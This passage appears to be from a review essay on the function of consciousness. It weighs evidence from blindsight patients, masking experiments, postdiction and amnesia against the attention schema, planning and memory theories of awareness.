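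Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with damage to the visual pathways. All eight reported at least a few experiences in the blind field. Four did so often, although some of what they described was hardly vision. One felt movement "like a vibration" and another said images looked washed out. The other four reported something on fewer than a tenth of trials, sometimes because they had moved their eyes. The patients only had to respond when they noticed a target, so the experiment did not test whether they could guess correctly about targets they hadn't noticed. It shows that a "blind" field is often not wholly blind, but it does not rule out blindsight.

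The same question arises with healthy people. According to *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, people perform at chance when they consistently report no perception at all. The large replication of Soto's experiment found a small effect that conflicts with this, though part of the effect may come from faint experiences or mistaken ratings.

### Binding without awareness

In the third case, people can apparently link a pattern's orientation with its location without awareness. Keizer and colleagues (2015) showed people two striped patches in succession and asked them to respond to the orientation of the second. If the brain has linked the first patch's orientation with its location, repeating one feature brings back the other. A second patch in the same place with a new orientation should therefore cause a conflict and slow people down, compared with a patch that repeats both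 features or neither.

Thorat and Chopra masked the first patch, adjusting the mask for each person until detection fell to chance. The conflict still slowed responses by 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 8.6 when the mask was ineffective. These delays did not differ significantly, and the researchers infer that the brain can bind an orientation to a location, keep the link briefly and retrieve it without awareness.

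The result is fragile, because the cost was no longer significant in either masking condition taken alone when the analysis included people who had done poorly on the main task. A cost that is a third smaller could also mean that awareness helps. The participants had no competing task, so the finding does not contradict the idea that binding requires *attention*, which Kuhbandner and colleagues used to explain memory for ignored pictures.

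The rest of the evidence in the review is weaker still. In an experiment by Klein and colleagues (2007), people had to look away from a target but sometimes looked at it by mistake. They more often corrected an error at once if they did not report it, but did better on the next trial if they acknowledged it. This might mean awareness helps people learn from a mistake but not correct it immediately. But the acknowledged errors were also larger, so people had more information about them. Murphy and Bloom (2015) found that a word made a related word easier to identify mainly when people could report the first word. But people reported the words at the end of the stream, so they may have seen and then forgotten some of the words they "missed".

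### Controlling attention

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory would explain why awareness and control of attention go together. Graziano starts from the principle that a complicated process is easier to control with a model of it. The brain uses a simplified model of the body to guide movement, and he proposes that it has a similar model of its own attention. Something can attract attention without being included in the model, but the brain then has trouble directing attention towards or away from it.

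Graziano adds that the same model provides the information on which people base the claim "I am aware of this". In his account, awareness seems to people like a simple, private and non-physical relation to an object because the model leaves out the brain mechanisms of attention.

The theory fits Tsushima's result if people were aware of the strong motion. It also allows for Kentridge's finding that discs influenced people who could not detect them. It implies that a viewer who never attended to the gorilla would normally not have been aware of it, while a viewer who attended briefly could have been aware of it and then forgotten. The theory does not as easily explain how Li's participants recognised animals at the edge of the screen, unless the brain also models diffuse attention.

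Computer models give the first step some support. Thorat and Chopra describe one that learned to represent attention because doing so was useful for control. But they consider the second step much less developed. A model of attention might explain why people say they are aware of a pain, but not why the pain hurts. It also doesn't yet explain GY's better bets, unless the brain models the reliability of its perceptions as well as its attention.

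### Planning for what is far away

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and his co-author Michel argue that conscious vision is too slow to guide immediate reactions. Part of their evidence is postdiction, in which a later event changes how an earlier one appears. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues (2019) showed people a moving stream of paired lines. In the first pair, one line was offset slightly to the left or right of the other, and people could say which with 75% accuracy. If a pair with the opposite offset appeared up to 450 milliseconds after the first, their accuracy fell to chance. Fleming and Michel infer that people had not yet consciously seen the first offset when the second appeared, because otherwise the second would have come too late to remove it.

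A slow process is useful only to an animal with time to wait. A fish in murky water detects a predator at the last moment, whereas animals on land can see roughly a hundred times as far and may have time to compare escape routes. Fleming and Michel therefore suggest that conscious vision evolved when vertebrates moved onto land. Planning also created the problem of telling an imagined predator from a real one. On their account, a perception is conscious when a monitoring system marks it as a reliable picture of the world at that moment.

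Phillips, in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, denies that postdiction shows awareness to be slow, or even sets a minimum for how long it takes. People might experience the first offset at once and then forget it when the second arrives, which is the amnesia explanation on a very short timescale. Fleming and Michel reply that participants fail to report the first offset even when they know about the effect and concentrate on the first pair. They add that one could also explain ordinary masking as forgetting, yet hardly anyone thinks people see the masked stimulus.

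Ward and Scholl's experiments could not rule out forgetting within a fraction of a second. If Fleming and Michel are right, information that disappears that quickly may never have become conscious, so there would be no experience to forget. But they accept that people might have experiences without access when attention is nearly absent, so they need not conclude that viewers who missed the gorilla had no experience of it.

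Browning and Veit (2026) use the senses of aquatic animals to challenge the evolutionary story, and suggest that consciousness has older roots. Fleming and Michel had already allowed for exceptions such as octopuses and reef fish, and they discuss aquatic animals again in *Looking ahead*, the reply to their critics. Fleming and Michel's account makes the testable prediction that fish in open water should not show such late postdictive effects.

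On the link between planning and consciousness, Fleming and Michel cite an experiment by Persaud and Cowey (2008) in which GY had to name the location *opposite* a grating. He could do this in his sighted field, but in his blind field he tended to name the grating's real location. Thorat and Chopra do not count this among their main cases, because GY located gratings with 95% accuracy in his sighted field but only 64% in his blind field. But he made more of these errors as the contrast of the gratings increased, whereas we would expect fewer if he simply lacked information.

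Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, object that planning and reality monitoring can both happen without consciousness. For example, in a computer model by Mugan and MacIver (2020), simulated prey that planned their escape survived more often than prey that relied on habit, especially in moderately cluttered surroundings. The model explains why planning is useful, but the prey did not need to experience anything to benefit from it.

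### Consciousness as part of memory

In *Consciousness as a Memory System* (2022), Budson, Richman and Kensinger propose that consciousness originally developed as part of episodic memory, the explicit memory for events in one's own life. Episodic memory is poor at keeping an accurate record but good at rearranging past events to plan for the future. They think consciousness probably evolved to make this rearrangement possible. In an interview with Neuroscience News, Budson says that people act unconsciously and consciously remember what they did about half a second later. Like Fleming and Michel, he was impressed by how little time musicians and athletes have to react.

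If experience is a kind of remembering, a viewer whose memory system never registered the gorilla did not experience it. The theory is compatible with a viewer experiencing the gorilla and then forgetting it, but not with the most extreme version of inattentional amnesia, in which she experiences it without her memory system ever registering it.

People with severe amnesia are an obvious test. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people whose memory failed after inflammation damaged the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Like Clive Wearing, they repeatedly felt that they had just become conscious. One compared it to waking from "a three-minute nap". Yet they were awake throughout, answered questions and described what they were experiencing.

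Servais and colleagues think the memory theory could explain this feeling, because the patients may be unable to connect one conscious moment with the one before. But that supports only the claim that memory joins experiences together. If each experience depended on the kind of memory these patients had lost, they should not have been aware of the room around them. Budson and colleagues could answer that some of the memory system survived, or that briefer forms of memory are enough. But the more kinds of memory they include, the less specific the theory is to episodic memory.

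Madan (2023), in *Memory and Consciousness*, draws on animal research to argue that consciousness can occur without episodic memory, and that episodic memories can become active without conscious retrieval. *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories* argues that people can also form episodic memories without awareness. The evidence for that claim comes from small effects in experiments with masked stimuli, so it is weaker evidence against Budson's theory than the evidence from the patients.

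### A function of access or of experience?

All three proposals give consciousness a function. Mudrik and colleagues, who hold that every conscious experience requires access, conclude that consciousness must have at least one function, since it enables people to report things. But they add that this function, and any others, may depend entirely on access and not on how the experience feels.

Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, treat the workspace and attention schema theories as explanations of access. They also claim, citing Chalmers's zombies, that phenomenal consciousness has no function by definition. This claim goes too far, because defining experience by how it feels or imagining a zombie does not settle whether experience has effects in actual people.

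Matching does not solve this problem. When Persaud and colleagues equated GY's scores, he still had more access to the gratings in his sighted field, where he could say that he had seen them and judge his answers better. Either the experience or the access could explain his better bets. Cause and effect could also be reversed. Kim and Chong suggest that consciousness may result from the brain's assessment of how strong and reliable its own information is. GY would then see the gratings in his sighted field partly because his brain could assess them better.

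The experiments described here do not rule out the view that experience accompanies access without affecting what people do. This view has the odd consequence that a viewer's experience of the gorilla does not cause her to say that she saw one. Defenders can reply that her report may still be accurate, since the same brain process produces both the experience and the report. But they need a reason to believe that the two go together, and reports alone cannot provide one, because on this view people would say the same things whether or not they had the experience.
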